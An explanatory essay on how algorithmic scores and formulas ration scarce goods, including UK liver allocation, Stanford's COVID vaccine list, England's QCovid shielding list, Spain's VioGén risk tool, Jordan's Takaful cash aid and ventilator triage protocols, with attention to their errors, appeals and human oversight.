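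Time spent waiting earns a patient on the main list no extra priority, which weakens the argument about further chances. A younger patient mostly moves up by getting sicker. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, one person who had a transplant at 39 described waiting more than three years and becoming too ill to work by the second year. Because the score measures only survival, it doesn't count years spent waiting or unable to work.

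Trivedi's patients also thought it unfair that people born with liver disease should lose out to people whose drinking had damaged their livers. The formula doesn't consider whether drinking caused the damage. Narayanan and colleagues argue that calculation favours utilitarian goals, since it is easier to count days of life than to agree on a penalty for drinking. They don't oppose utilitarian allocation, but they want the public to choose it openly. Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) reports that AI and doctors disagree about who should get a kidney, so general-purpose AI wouldn't settle the matter either.

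### When cancer seemed to prolong life

The designers chose the five-year limit knowingly, even if they underestimated its effects. But patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the main type of liver cancer in adults, rarely received a liver through the score in the scheme's first three years, excluding a break during the pandemic. Nobody intended this. These patients made up about a fifth of the adults who joined the non-emergency list in the year before the scheme began.

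The fault was in the prediction of survival without a transplant. Patients with cancer were predicted to live longer than otherwise identical patients without it, which no doctor would believe. Their benefit scores were therefore lower.

The error probably happened because the designers used separate models for the two groups, each built from a different set of past patients. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the old records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. A similar error occurred in a well-known pneumonia model, which rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care.

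The pneumonia researchers spotted their error before anyone used the model. The liver error was harder to see because no single weight stood for "has cancer", even though both liver models had readable weights. To find it, someone had to run the same patient's data through both models and compare the results. This is essentially the test for tracking that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed, which is to check what a system would do if the facts were different. The designers could have run it before 2018, because it needs no new patients.

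A reader who commented on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues thought the criticism was excessive. The reader cited a reply in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, which said that young cancer patients tend to have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. The reader added that MELD, an American severity score that critics prefer, also has problems with cancer. These are good reasons to think that some cancer patients should wait and that no replacement would be simple, but they don't explain why a patient with a tumour should be predicted to live longer than an otherwise identical patient without one.

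NHSBT updated the weights and the baseline curves on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the launch. In April 2025 the seven patient groups were still asking whether the change had worked.

### Did fewer people die?

Narayanan and colleagues, who criticise the score severely, accept that follow-up studies show it saves more lives than the system it replaced. NHSBT's own figures are less clear. The *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives the percentage of adults who died on the list, or left it because they had become too ill, within a year of joining. This was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since, depending on the year. Within two years of joining, it was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since.

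So the best years were clearly better than before, and the worst were about the same or slightly worse. Some of the bad results may be due to the pandemic, when four of the seven centres temporarily stopped adult transplants. Some of the good results may be due to sharing livers nationally, which would have helped very sick patients in regions with few donors under almost any sensible formula. The score and national sharing were introduced on the same day, so their effects are hard to separate.

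NHSBT found no significant difference in one-year post-transplant survival before and after the scheme began, so giving more livers to older patients doesn't seem to have wasted organs, at least in the short run.

### Who could change the ranking

Committee members had the most power over the score. The Liver Advisory Group advises NHSBT on how to allocate livers. Under NHSBT's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups*, two clinicians from each transplant centre attend. Each centre has one vote, and so does a representative for children. The chair votes only to break a tie. NHSBT's medical director and senior managers make the final decisions.

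Those terms let patients comment but gave them no vote. In 2015, three years before the launch, one patient group identified the problem with the five-year limit. It warned that the limit "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients", that young adults would compete directly with everyone else, and that a long wait could deprive them of a career or a family.

Patients may have more influence now. *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025), a newsletter from NHSBT's medical director for transplantation, reported that NHSBT had recruited patient partners for all its organ advisory groups. The groups now need these partners present to have a quorum.

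Surgeons decide whether to accept a liver for the patient named in the offer, and they often say no. Of the 4,910 livers that reached the two adult lists, named patients received 2,598, or 53%. Sixty-nine patients had at least 11 offers each, and one had 34. A surgeon may refuse a liver because it is damaged or because the patient is too ill at the time, but can't accept it for someone else. In the super-urgent group, a surgeon can ask to take a liver out of turn, but only after talking to the surgeons whose patients are ahead.

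Doctors have much more freedom with livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. NHSBT offers these first to the centre in whose zone the donor died, and doctors there choose the patient. These livers accounted for about a quarter of liver transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. In *NLOS*, PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease often diagnosed in a person's twenties or thirties, calls this freedom a lifeline for some of its members. But these livers are about twice as likely to fail, so a young patient passed over because of their score may get one sooner but at a higher risk.

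Patients had almost no control. Narayanan and colleagues retell the *Financial Times* story of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, who found out by accident that a score would decide her place. Her doctors knew little about it. When she asked the NHS to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web calculator by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and used it to see how strongly age affected the result. She also learned that no doctor could override her score and that she had nowhere to appeal.

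### Switching the score off, and changing it by accident

On 27 March 2020, NHSBT's medical team and the chair of the Liver Advisory Group suspended offers to named patients because of COVID-19. The program still helped decide which centre got an offer, but the centre could give the liver to any clinically urgent patient. Centres performed 140 non-emergency adult liver transplants during the suspension, which ended on 9 July.

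The suspension worked because the people who ordered it had clear authority and because doctors at the centres could choose patients themselves. They were practised at this because they already did it for livers from the other kind of donor.

Another change was unintended. When NHSBT updated its kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, the update also affected how many patients appeared by name when the liver program matched a liver. NHSBT calls the alteration "unexpected and untested". Neither the committee nor the surgeons had agreed to it, and staff removed it eight days later. A surgeon who received an offer that week would have had little chance of noticing, because a patient's name would also be missing if the patient wasn't a match.

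The committees have also deliberately departed from the statistical models. Being in hospital was a statistically significant predictor in the models for patients without cancer, but NHSBT set its weight to zero on 23 May 2023, after a monitoring committee and the Liver Advisory Group's core group had discussed it. This was a proper use of their authority, since a factor can predict well and still be a bad basis for priority. But the October 2025 policy still lists hospital status among the 16 recipient factors, with no note about the change, so a patient reading the list would reasonably think that it counted.

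### The 2025 review

NHSBT reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. PSC Support's September response to a late draft of the review describes its main recommendations. The draft recommended that the new scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable, that patients and doctors have a tool to calculate priority scores, and that patients be able to appeal their priority. It also recommended a simpler design that could bring cancer and variant syndromes into one system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.

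The draft seems to move the goal back towards need, defined more broadly so that it could include quality of life. PSC Support agrees, as long as the new score doesn't rely only on the risk of death. According to the draft, doctors lack well-tested ways to measure quality of life for this purpose. If they do find one, they will still have to decide how to weigh symptoms such as constant itching against length of life.

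Removing age from the score would be easier, but it could make predictions worse, since older patients often do die sooner without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues would rather collect longer-term data or limit how far recipients' ages can depart from what society thinks is fair. Adjusting for age might have a similar effect, depending on how statisticians do it. A public calculator would let patients test the result themselves, as Meredith did. An appeal would need more, including a record of the patient's data and the weights in use on the night the organ was offered.

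PSC Support complained that NHSBT had left some previously agreed changes undone for more than five years, and it called for better IT. In his December 2025 newsletter, Manas announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of implementing it. As of early December 2026, NHSBT doesn't appear to have announced a replacement score or a date for one.

NHSBT can choose to change a rule. On 2 December 2026 it announced that children, who had been waiting five times as long as adults, would get much higher priority for adult donor hearts from the following week. Doctors and families had campaigned against the old rule, which put children behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

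### Appeals about joining the list and appeals about rank

The UK already has a National Appeals Panel for liver transplants, but it only decides whether a patient who doesn't meet the usual criteria may join the list. The centre making the appeal can't take part. The other six centres have one vote each, and an appeal needs four votes to succeed. One review of the panel's work found that it had approved all ten appeals for children. Of the adults who received a transplant after a successful appeal, 90% were alive five years later, so the panel has evidently admitted people whom the usual criteria would have wrongly excluded.

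A successful appeal gets a patient onto the list. After that, the score determines their rank, and the panel has no say in it. Appeals over rank are harder to run because moving one patient up means moving another down.

American hospitals rank most liver patients by MELD, a score that measures how urgently they need a transplant. For years, a hospital that thinks the score understates a patient's urgency has been able to request a higher one. It can make this request to the National Liver Review Board, according to *Ongoing Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* by OPTN, the national network that sets American transplant policy. The board, which began work in 2019, uses written guidance, and a hospital can appeal if the board refuses its request, according to OPTN's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board*.

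*18 Month Impact of the National Liver Review Board* (Foutz, Noreen and colleagues, 2022) compared results before and after the board took over. The new system approved more requests automatically, and reviewers settled cases faster. A smaller share of transplants went to patients with exceptions, while patients without them received transplants at a higher rate. The paper presents this as an improvement because some patients without exceptions were more urgently ill. An appeals process for the UK score would need a similar check, or patients whose doctors write better appeals could move ahead of other patients.

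American kidney allocation shows how to correct an error for a whole group. Patients can build up waiting time, which counts heavily towards getting a kidney, once they begin dialysis or their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. For years, laboratories used equations that gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test results. One common equation raised the estimate by about 16%, so a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got almost 21, and had to get sicker before building up any waiting time.

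In 2022, OPTN barred hospitals from using these equations for kidney listing. It then told hospitals to search their lists for Black patients whose waiting time should have started earlier and to apply to have the lost time restored, so patients didn't each have to discover the problem and appeal. But a hospital needed old test results to show when a patient would have qualified, and the correction came too late for people who had already died waiting.

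## How people are classified for vaccines, police protection and aid

Doctors examine patients before a liver score ranks them, but hospitals, health services, police forces and welfare agencies use formulas on much larger groups, often without anyone examining the people first. Some formulas rank people for a fixed supply, while others set a threshold above which everyone receives protection.

### Stanford's first 5,000 doses

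In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a hospital system in California, had 5,000 doses of the new Pfizer vaccine for a first round of staff vaccinations and used a formula to choose who would get them. Karen Hao, a journalist who had investigated the formula, told Wood in *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* that it was a set of rules turned into numbers. It was meant to combine age, department and exposure to the virus. Many of the other hospitals Hao contacted used department alone.

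Stanford had about 1,300 residents (medical graduates still in training), and the formula chose seven of them. ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* quotes one resident who had delivered babies for mothers with COVID-19. She complained that senior doctors who had been working from home by video came first. That same week, Stanford asked residents to volunteer for intensive-care shifts because it expected a surge in cases.

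According to an email from a chief resident, the residents lost out because they were young and had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation, presumably since they rotate between departments.

Adding up points can easily produce a result like this. In an invented example, a hospital gives up to 50 points for age and up to 50 for exposure. A 68-year-old doctor who sees patients by video gets 45 for age and 10 for exposure, for a total of 55. A 28-year-old resident on a COVID ward gets 5 for age and 45 for exposure, for a total of 50, and ranks lower. If the resident has no location on file and the program treats the blank as zero exposure, the resident's total drops to 5.

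Experts interviewed for *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) thought the formula probably aimed to prevent deaths rather than infections. That goal is defensible and would explain the weight on age, since older people are much more likely to die of COVID-19. But an older doctor who stays at home is unlikely to catch the virus at work. The formula apparently used a job's usual risk and ignored how much exposure staff actually had that winter.

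The state's own guidance, the California Department of Public Health's *Guidelines to Californias Health Departments Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccine During Phase 1A* (2020), instead put two groups first. One was residents of nursing homes and similar places, who made up less than 1% of the population but 34% of COVID-19 deaths. The other was up to 2 million people whose work in health or long-term care exposed them to the virus.

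Doses would run short even within these groups, so the guidance ranked health workers by type of workplace, then by how vulnerable the local population was, and then by individual traits. The main individual trait was exposure at work, ahead of age, medical conditions and race or ethnicity.

In a sequence like this, age only decides the order among people with similar exposure, so the resident on the COVID ward comes first no matter how many points a hospital would give for age. This method is also crude, because a small difference in exposure can outweigh a forty-year age difference. But mistakes are easier to spot because anyone can see which step put one person ahead of another.

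A trial run would probably have exposed Stanford's problem quickly. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, suggested to Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have asked staff to enter their job, age and level of training, then checked who ranked highest. Even someone who didn't know the right weights could see that prioritizing only seven of 1,300 residents was wrong. Beam guessed that the developers skipped this step because they understood every factor in the formula and assumed it would produce the result they intended.

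In a letter sent on Thursday 17 December, the chief residents wrote that, as they understood it, someone had identified the error on Tuesday and Stanford had decided to release the list without revising it. Stanford didn't tell ProPublica whether the formula was flawed, so this remains the residents' account. If it is right, people with the authority to suspend the list had two days to do so and didn't, which would make it hard to blame the formula, as Stanford's leaders at first did.

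Wamsley reported in *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* that the residents protested on Friday morning and Stanford apologised the same day. Mary Hawn, who chaired the surgery department, asked colleagues with a place in the first round to bring a resident who saw patients and let the resident have the dose. This remedy relied on the people who had benefited from the mistake to override it, and it only helped residents whose department head thought of it.

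Stanford then revised the plan and set up a committee to represent all its staff. It hoped to offer every frontline worker a dose within about two weeks, so the mistake would have delayed most residents' protection by a few weeks, though during a surge. Hao pointed out that no residents had helped design the formula and that staff had no channel for reporting problems with it.

### England's shielding list

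England's Shielded Patient List recorded people at high risk from COVID-19, whom the government advised to stay at home. NHS England's *Shielding and protecting the most vulnerable* describes three ways of adding people to it: national rules based on medical conditions, a decision by a GP or hospital doctor, and a statistical model called QCovid. By early 2021 the first two had added 2.2 million people, according to the Office for National Statistics.

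Researchers at Oxford developed QCovid to estimate a person's risk of catching COVID-19 and dying of it. NHS Digital, the health service's data agency, used it in February 2021, as its *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* explains. The agency took each person's age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index (BMI), postcode, illnesses and treatments from seven national datasets, and used the postcode as a measure of how deprived the area was. Nobody had to apply, and most people probably didn't know that NHS Digital was assessing them.

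England's Chief Medical Officer set the threshold after consulting senior clinicians. People went on the list if their risk of catching the virus and dying was at least 0.5%, or at least ten times that of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors. In the Oxford research, most people who died would have scored at or above these levels.

The second test added people to the list even if their risk was still small. Suppose a healthy 30-year-old has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching the virus and dying. A 30-year-old with ten times that risk has a 1 in 10,000 chance, which is a fiftieth of the 0.5% threshold, but still goes on the list.

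The government announced that 1.7 million people would be added to the list, and the eventual count was about 1.5 million. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, found that 275,000 of those added were under 40. People on the list could register for government support. Pulse also reported that GPs were to prioritise 820,000 of the new patients for vaccination.

NHS England reassured doctors in a letter that the Office for National Statistics had tested QCovid on separate data and found its performance "excellent", as measured by Harrell's C. To calculate it, statisticians take pairs of people and count how often the one who died sooner had the higher predicted risk. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

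Harrell's C measures how well a model ranks people by risk. If QCovid had doubled everyone's estimated risk, the ranking and the score would have stayed the same, but many more people would have crossed the 0.5% threshold. When a model is used with a threshold, its risk estimates also need to be about the right size, which Harrell's C doesn't measure.

### Gaps in the record

Many records had gaps, and NHS Digital filled them cautiously. If a person's ethnicity was missing, the program used the ethnicity with the highest risk. If BMI was missing, it used 31, which counts as obese. If the postcode was missing, it used the national average for deprivation. So two equally healthy people could fall on different sides of the risk threshold because one had an incomplete record.

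Stanford's residents had apparently lost points because of a blank field, while a blank in an English patient's record usually made the patient more likely to be put on the shielding list. This caution made sense because shielding was only advice, and wrongly including someone might keep them at home for six weeks unnecessarily, while wrongly leaving someone off could lead to their death. The government stopped recommending shielding on 1 April 2021.

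The caution still caused a noticeable error. The model put some women on the list who had recovered from diabetes developed during pregnancy, because their records could make them look like people with ordinary diabetes. Women with no other significant condition, a BMI between 16 and 41 and a recent blood-sugar test below the diabetic range could ask to come off the list. They kept their earlier vaccination.

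Doctors had more control over this list than surgeons have over a liver ranking. NHS Digital added patients first and let doctors review them afterwards, to save time and reduce GPs' workload. GPs could add or remove patients at any time, and could assess a patient individually with newer data. The patient's record showed that QCovid had put them on the list and whether the program had used a default value for missing data, so doctors knew where to look for mistakes.

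NHS Digital also protected earlier human decisions by not running the model on anyone whose own doctor had already taken them off the list or individually assessed them as low or medium risk. GPs could also look up patients who had fallen below the threshold, including some who had only just missed it. This didn't cover people the agency had skipped because it thought they couldn't reach the threshold, so it advised GPs to assess anyone they were worried about.

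### Police protection in Spain

A wrong assessment can be far more dangerous when the threat is another person. Since July 2007, Spanish police have used the VioGén system to assess women who have suffered violence from a partner or former partner. By January 2025 they had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments for over 831,500 women. The Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) sets out the current procedure.

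An officer fills in a form about the latest assault, earlier violence, the man, the woman, her children and anything else that adds to the danger, marking each indicator "yes", "no" or "don't know". Officers must fill in the form even if the woman makes no complaint, and should check her account against witnesses, relatives and documents where possible. They must finish the first assessment before the woman leaves the police station, and then have up to 72 hours to improve it before it goes to the court.

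The program assigns one of four levels. Each level carries compulsory police duties, on top of those for the levels below it.

| Risk level | Main police duties | Later reassessments due within |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give her emergency numbers and safety advice, and keep in contact by phone or in person | 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Interview her in person, patrol occasionally near her home, work and children's school, and go with her to court if there may be a risk | 30 days |
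| High | Check the man's movements often and at random, and ask prosecutors to have him fitted with a tracking device | 7 days |
| Extreme | Protect her in person around the clock until the threat passes, and monitor the man intensively | 72 hours |

The program can also flag a case as potentially lethal. The police report then warns the judge and recommends a further assessment by the court.

Officers may raise the level if they have evidence that the form doesn't cover, but they may not lower it. An officer who thinks a level is too high has to keep it until a new assessment brings it down, so the ministry is only partly right that the officer makes the final decision, whether or not the officer agrees with the program. The rule is still sensible, because someone could die for lack of a patrol, whereas an unnecessary patrol only takes up police time.

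Police time is limited, so VioGén's classification of women also affects how police divide that time among them. The system had almost 75,000 active cases at the time of a speech by Spain's interior minister, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *El sistema VioGén, modelo de referencia internacional*. Police couldn't guard that many women around the clock. If a unit can't manage all its compulsory duties, its officers have to tell their superiors and record the problem in the system. An officer who raises a woman's risk level may therefore create work that the officer's own unit can't do, which is a reason to hesitate.

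### Deaths among women at low or medium risk

In a 2025 article, Morondo Taramundi describes the public alarm in Spain when it emerged that VioGén had given medium or low risk ratings to many of the women who were later killed. Much of the public learned only then that the police used such a system.

These deaths are a serious warning, but they don't by themselves prove that the program ranks women badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90,000 women are at low risk and 1 in 10,000 is killed, while 1,000 are at high risk and 1 in 250 is killed. Nine women die in the low-risk group and four in the high-risk group. Most of the dead had a low rating, even though a woman in the high-risk group was 40 times as likely to be killed.

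Police protection makes the figures harder to interpret. If police guard women at extreme risk and prevent most killings among them, few of the women killed will come from that group. The pneumonia model misjudged patients with asthma for the same reason.

To judge VioGén fairly, researchers would need the number of women at each risk level, what happened to them and what protection they got. Martínez, García and colleagues complain in *Policía predictiva* that researchers outside the ministry can't get enough data to find faults or suggest improvements, so they can't easily check how often the system puts a woman at the wrong level. The paper also cites a 2019 study that found less repeat violence when police used VioGén, but warns that the available data are scarce.

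In his speech the minister defended VioGén by citing the 720,000 cases monitored and the personal safety plans for 630,000 women and children. He also said there was no room for complacency and that the ministry had changed its procedures. These figures reflect how much police work relies on VioGén, but a woman can have a safety plan and still be assigned the wrong risk level. Spain's Ministry of the Interior also has a board that reviews fatal cases. Such reviews can reveal dangers that the form does not capture, especially if the board compares those who died with women at the same risk level who survived.

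The latest version of the software, VioGén-2, began running in October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy. The new rules for using it took effect in mid-2025 and replaced six earlier instructions. The program doesn't learn from new cases or adjust its own cut-offs, so only people can change them.

The new rules also abolished a fifth level, "no risk detected". The ministry admitted that the name didn't fit, because some women at that level were later attacked, a few of them seriously. Women who would have been placed there now start at "low". This is an improvement, because the old name could have falsely reassured women, but the change of name doesn't add any police.

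Police have to tell each woman her risk level and the main factors behind it. She may be able to point out a mistake, and new information or a request from a judge or prosecutor can trigger a reassessment. But the ministry warns officers that victims are often confused, play down the violence or blame themselves. A woman in that state may not object to a level that is too low, and her own answers may have produced it.

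### Estimating a family's income in Jordan

Jordan's National Aid Fund, a government agency, pays cash to poor families through a programme now officially named Unified Cash Transfer, though many people call it Takaful. A family gets at least 40 dinars a month (about $56), and larger families get more.

Many applicants have informal jobs, so the fund can't simply look up what they earn. It uses a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's income from things officials can observe more easily. The formula's designers used a national survey from 2017 and 2018 to work out how strongly features such as education, housing and location correlated with income. The fund applies the resulting weights to each new applicant.

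Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, give the calculation that decides a household's rank:

X = the higher of estimated income and reported income ÷ household size

The fund gives places to the households with the lowest X first, until it runs out. Suppose a family of five reports an income of 250 dinars a month, but its flat, car and electricity bills suggest 400. The fund uses 400, so X is 80 dinars per person instead of 50.

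In Jordan, a family's reported income replaces the estimate only if it is higher. A family whose income is overestimated therefore can't fix the error by reporting its true income, and any correction makes a family look richer and so less likely to get help. Spain also allows a risk level to be changed in only one direction, but the change can only add protection.

Before ranking households, the fund uses eleven filters to remove those it considers too well off. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) lists two of them, owning a car less than five years old and owning a business worth at least 3,000 dinars. The ranking formula used 57 indicators. The fund gave Human Rights Watch examples but refused to publish the full list or the weights, saying that they were "constantly changing".

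Some of the indicators can mislead. The formula treats high electricity use as a sign of wealth, but poor families often live in badly insulated flats with old appliances that use more power. An old car counts against a family even if they need it to fetch water. One man in a southern village had six or seven cars registered in his name because neighbours had transferred them to him before they applied.

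Another problem was that the application form rejected living expenses far above income, because the fund had found applicants who claimed high expenses and no income. Officials said they allowed a gap of about 20%. But a coffee-shop worker in Amman earned 250 dinars a month and spent 460, covering the difference partly with money from relatives abroad. He had to enter lower expenses to submit the form.

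Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had inflated their income or understated their expenses for this reason. Inflating income is riskier, because the fund ranks a family by its reported income whenever that is higher than the estimate. A family could therefore lose its place by reporting income it didn't have.

The clearest error was in household size, because the fund counted only Jordanian citizens and Jordanian women usually can't pass their citizenship to their children. One woman with four children had a family income of 300 dinars a month, or 60 dinars each, well below the 2018 poverty line of about 100. The formula would have treated her as one person living on 300. She reapplied three times under these rules, and the fund rejected her each time.

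Human Rights Watch interviewed 70 people and opposes this kind of targeting in principle, so its cases don't show how common these problems are. But the fund confirmed most of the rules behind these cases, including the one on citizenship. The World Bank, which helped pay for the programme and develop the formula, called the programme one of the most cost-effective ways of reducing poverty in Jordan. Its staff had also tested the formula on survey data and found that it matched families' actual poverty well.

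### Poor, but "not among the poorest"

An exclusion error happens when a programme misses someone it was meant to reach. In 2023, Human Rights Watch called on Jordan to publish Takaful's exclusion errors and the reasons for them. It said the World Bank expected to release an evaluation of the formula that July.

Even a perfect formula would have left out most poor families. About 580,000 households were living below the poverty line in 2022, according to Human Rights Watch's *Jordan Should Take Social Protection All the Way* (2023), and the programme had room for about 120,000. At least 460,000 poor households, or 79%, would have gone without this aid. The programme had grown to more than 170,000 households by 2023, partly by absorbing families from an older scheme, but that would still leave out about 70% of the number who were poor in 2022. Rejected families got a message saying they were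 "not among the poorest", which could be true even of a family that couldn't pay its rent.

The cut-off also separates families who barely differ, so comparing households just above and just below it is almost like comparing two randomly assigned groups. Janz and Nimeh made this comparison and found that children in families with the aid were more likely to be in school, but they didn't find the hoped-for rise in income.

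A rejected family can appeal online, by phone or at a local office. Between January and October 2022, the fund received about 100,000 appeals, more than 900 for each of the 107 employees working on Takaful. The fund said it had responded to 98% of complaints, but when the mother of four appealed, it confirmed its decision without telling her why. In a 2020 survey, 75% of applicants hadn't known they could complain about registration.

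Staff could correct some mistakes through home visits, after which the program ranked the family again. The visits had problems too. One couple said an interviewer on a video call asked them to point the camera at "something messy" to show that they were really in need.

The fund was also slow to remove families whose circumstances had greatly improved. It could re-score households every month, but it didn't remove these families until the summer of 2024. The delay gave them some security, which poor families badly need, but it also kept places from others who were waiting.

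Human Rights Watch would replace the ranking with payments to everyone in simple categories, such as children and old people. It cites an estimate that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, not much more than the 240 million Jordan budgeted for the National Aid Fund in 2023. A family could easily check whether it qualified, since a child's age is on the birth certificate. But some of the money would go to families who don't need it, so the poorest could get less than they do now unless the budget grew.

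### Who is harmed by a mistake, and who notices

As with livers, someone mistakenly ranked too high can take another person's place. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book, points out that reducing mistaken payments to people who aren't poor is therefore one way to reach more of the poor. The person who loses the place usually can't tell that this has happened. A family just below Takaful's cut-off would need the weights and other families' data to prove that it should have ranked higher.

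Stanford's residents were unusually well placed to notice the problem because they worked alongside the people who had been chosen, knew who had been treating patients, and could share information with a thousand colleagues. Takaful applicants also compared themselves with their neighbours, but they couldn't see how the formula worked. Several suspected that families with connections got the money, though Human Rights Watch couldn't confirm this.

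An institution that uses a threshold can often include doubtful cases without taking anything from anyone else, as NHS Digital did with its shielding advice. People listed by mistake get a letter and can question it, but people left off by mistake get no letter, so somebody else has to look for them. England's GPs could search for patients just below the threshold. In Spain, the man threatening a woman may know the most about the danger she faces, and he has no reason to correct her score.

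When supplies are short, giving more people priority affects others, as happened when England added 820,000 people to its priority list for vaccination. Aid agencies face the same problem when donors withdraw money, as the United States and several European governments did in 2025. If a programme has to shrink from 170,000 households to 120,000, 50,000 households lose their aid even if nothing in their lives or records has changed. Appealing against their scores won't help them, because the scores may be correct.

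## Triage when hospitals run short

Triage means sorting patients by urgency or expected benefit when doctors can't treat them all at once. Emergency departments do it every day, mostly to decide whom to see first. In a disaster, hospitals may also have to decide who goes without treatment. Most of Stanford's residents could wait a few weeks for a vaccine, but a patient whose lungs have failed can't wait long for a ventilator, which normally supports only one person at a time. Some American states had written rules for deciding who goes without years before COVID-19.

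### From normal care to crisis standards

Crisis standards of care are rules that replace normal standards of treatment when a disaster leaves too few staff, beds or machines. Hospitals are supposed to try everything else first, including postponing planned operations, as New York's did in 2020. New York City's *COVID-19 Patient Surge Crisis Care* also covers bringing in outside staff and discharging patients to other sites before it covers triage.

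Han and Koch (2020) explain in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* that stockpiling ventilators helps less than one might expect. Hospitals would still lack trained staff to run the extra machines. Hospitals also use different ventilator models, which makes sharing difficult, and they lease most of their ventilators because owning them isn't cost-effective.

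The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020), a model policy for hospitals, sets two conditions for starting triage. Intensive care must be overwhelmed, or about to be, despite every effort to expand it, and a regional authority must have declared a public health emergency. A hospital therefore can't lower its standards on its own, and an emergency declaration alone doesn't justify triage while it has free beds.

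In New York, state authorities would apply the rules across the state at the same time, because otherwise one hospital might refuse a patient a ventilator while a similar hospital nearby had some to spare. New Mexico planned for the same problem in its Department of Health's *Appendix E. Update Triage Protocol* (2021), under which each hospital has its own triage board and officers, and a statewide board handles transfers between hospitals.

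Crisis standards allow a hospital to refuse a ventilator to a patient who would benefit from it, or to take one away from a patient who is doing badly so that somebody else can have it. Both would normally be unacceptable. The standards apply to everyone who needs a ventilator, including people hurt in car crashes. Patients who don't get one still receive other treatment and palliative care.

### New York's protocol, step by step

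New York published a draft protocol in 2007, and other states copied it widely. The final version for adults, in the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), followed public comments and 13 focus groups. The task force's members included doctors, lawyers, a rabbi and a delegate of the Catholic archdiocese. They aimed to save the most lives and counted a life as saved if the patient survived the acute illness, however long the patient lived afterwards.

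A triage officer, not the treating doctor, decides who gets a ventilator, or a committee does if the hospital has enough staff for one. The treating doctor examines the patient and sends data to the officer, who relies on it because they have no contact with the patient.

The officer first checks a short list of exclusions, conditions likely to kill the patient almost immediately whatever doctors do, such as a cardiac arrest that doesn't respond to treatment. The task force shortened the 2007 list by removing kidney dialysis, because needing it doesn't predict death in the short term, and widespread cancer with a poor prognosis, because doctors could interpret that criterion too differently. It also refused to exclude patients with a "do not resuscitate" order, since declining resuscitation doesn't mean declining a ventilator.

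Doctors next score each patient using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). They give 0 to 4 points for each of six systems (lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and brain), for a total of 0 to 24, with higher totals for sicker patients. Patients scoring up to about 7 are coded red and have first priority for a ventilator. Those scoring 8 to 11 are yellow and get a ventilator if no red patient needs it. Patients with higher scores are blue and come last, while green patients are well enough to manage without a ventilator.

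If several adults have the same code and no medical evidence separates them, the officer holds a lottery. The task force rejected "first come, first served" because poorer patients may lack transport and some minority patients may put off going to hospital out of distrust. Old age never counts against anyone. A patient aged 17 or younger can get priority in a tie with an adult, but only if both are about equally likely to survive.

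A patient can lose a ventilator after receiving one. The officer reviews each patient after 48 hours, after 120 hours and then every 48 hours, and expects more improvement each time. Blue patients lose their ventilators first, then yellow patients if necessary. A red patient who is improving always keeps the ventilator.

COVID-19 exposed a serious fault in this timetable. Patients typically needed a ventilator for 10 to 14 days, so a hospital following the rules strictly could have withdrawn it on the fifth day from people who were on course to recover. Han and Koch, who worked for the task force, advised hospitals not to apply the timetable strictly to COVID-19 patients. They noted that, as of mid-2020, no American state or hospital had officially used SOFA to allocate ventilators, so nobody had validated it for that purpose.

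### Three patients and one ventilator

The 3 April 2020 version of Pittsburgh's policy excludes no one who would normally qualify for intensive care. Each patient gets a priority score from 1 to 8, and patients with the lowest scores come first. A SOFA total below 6 is worth 1 point, 6 to 8 is worth 2, 9 to 11 is worth 3, and 12 or more is worth 4. The officer then adds 2 points if the patient would probably die within five years even after recovering from the acute illness, or 4 points if within one year.

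The three patients below are invented. They arrive on the same evening, and the hospital has one ventilator left.

| Patient | SOFA | Longer-term outlook | New York code | Pittsburgh points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, 70 | 5 | Heart failure, less than five years to live | Red | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Maria, 45 | 8 | No serious long-term illness | Yellow | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Tom, 25 | 12 | No serious long-term illness | Blue | 4 + 0 = 4 |

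Frank gets the ventilator in New York because he is the only red patient, but under Pittsburgh's policy Maria gets it. Both officers worked from the same test results, and neither made a mistake.

Small changes could alter the Pittsburgh result. If Frank's doctors thought he had six years to live instead of four, he would lose the 2 extra points and come first. If instead Maria's SOFA total were 9, she and Frank would tie. Tom is the youngest but comes last under both systems, because neither improves his score for being young.

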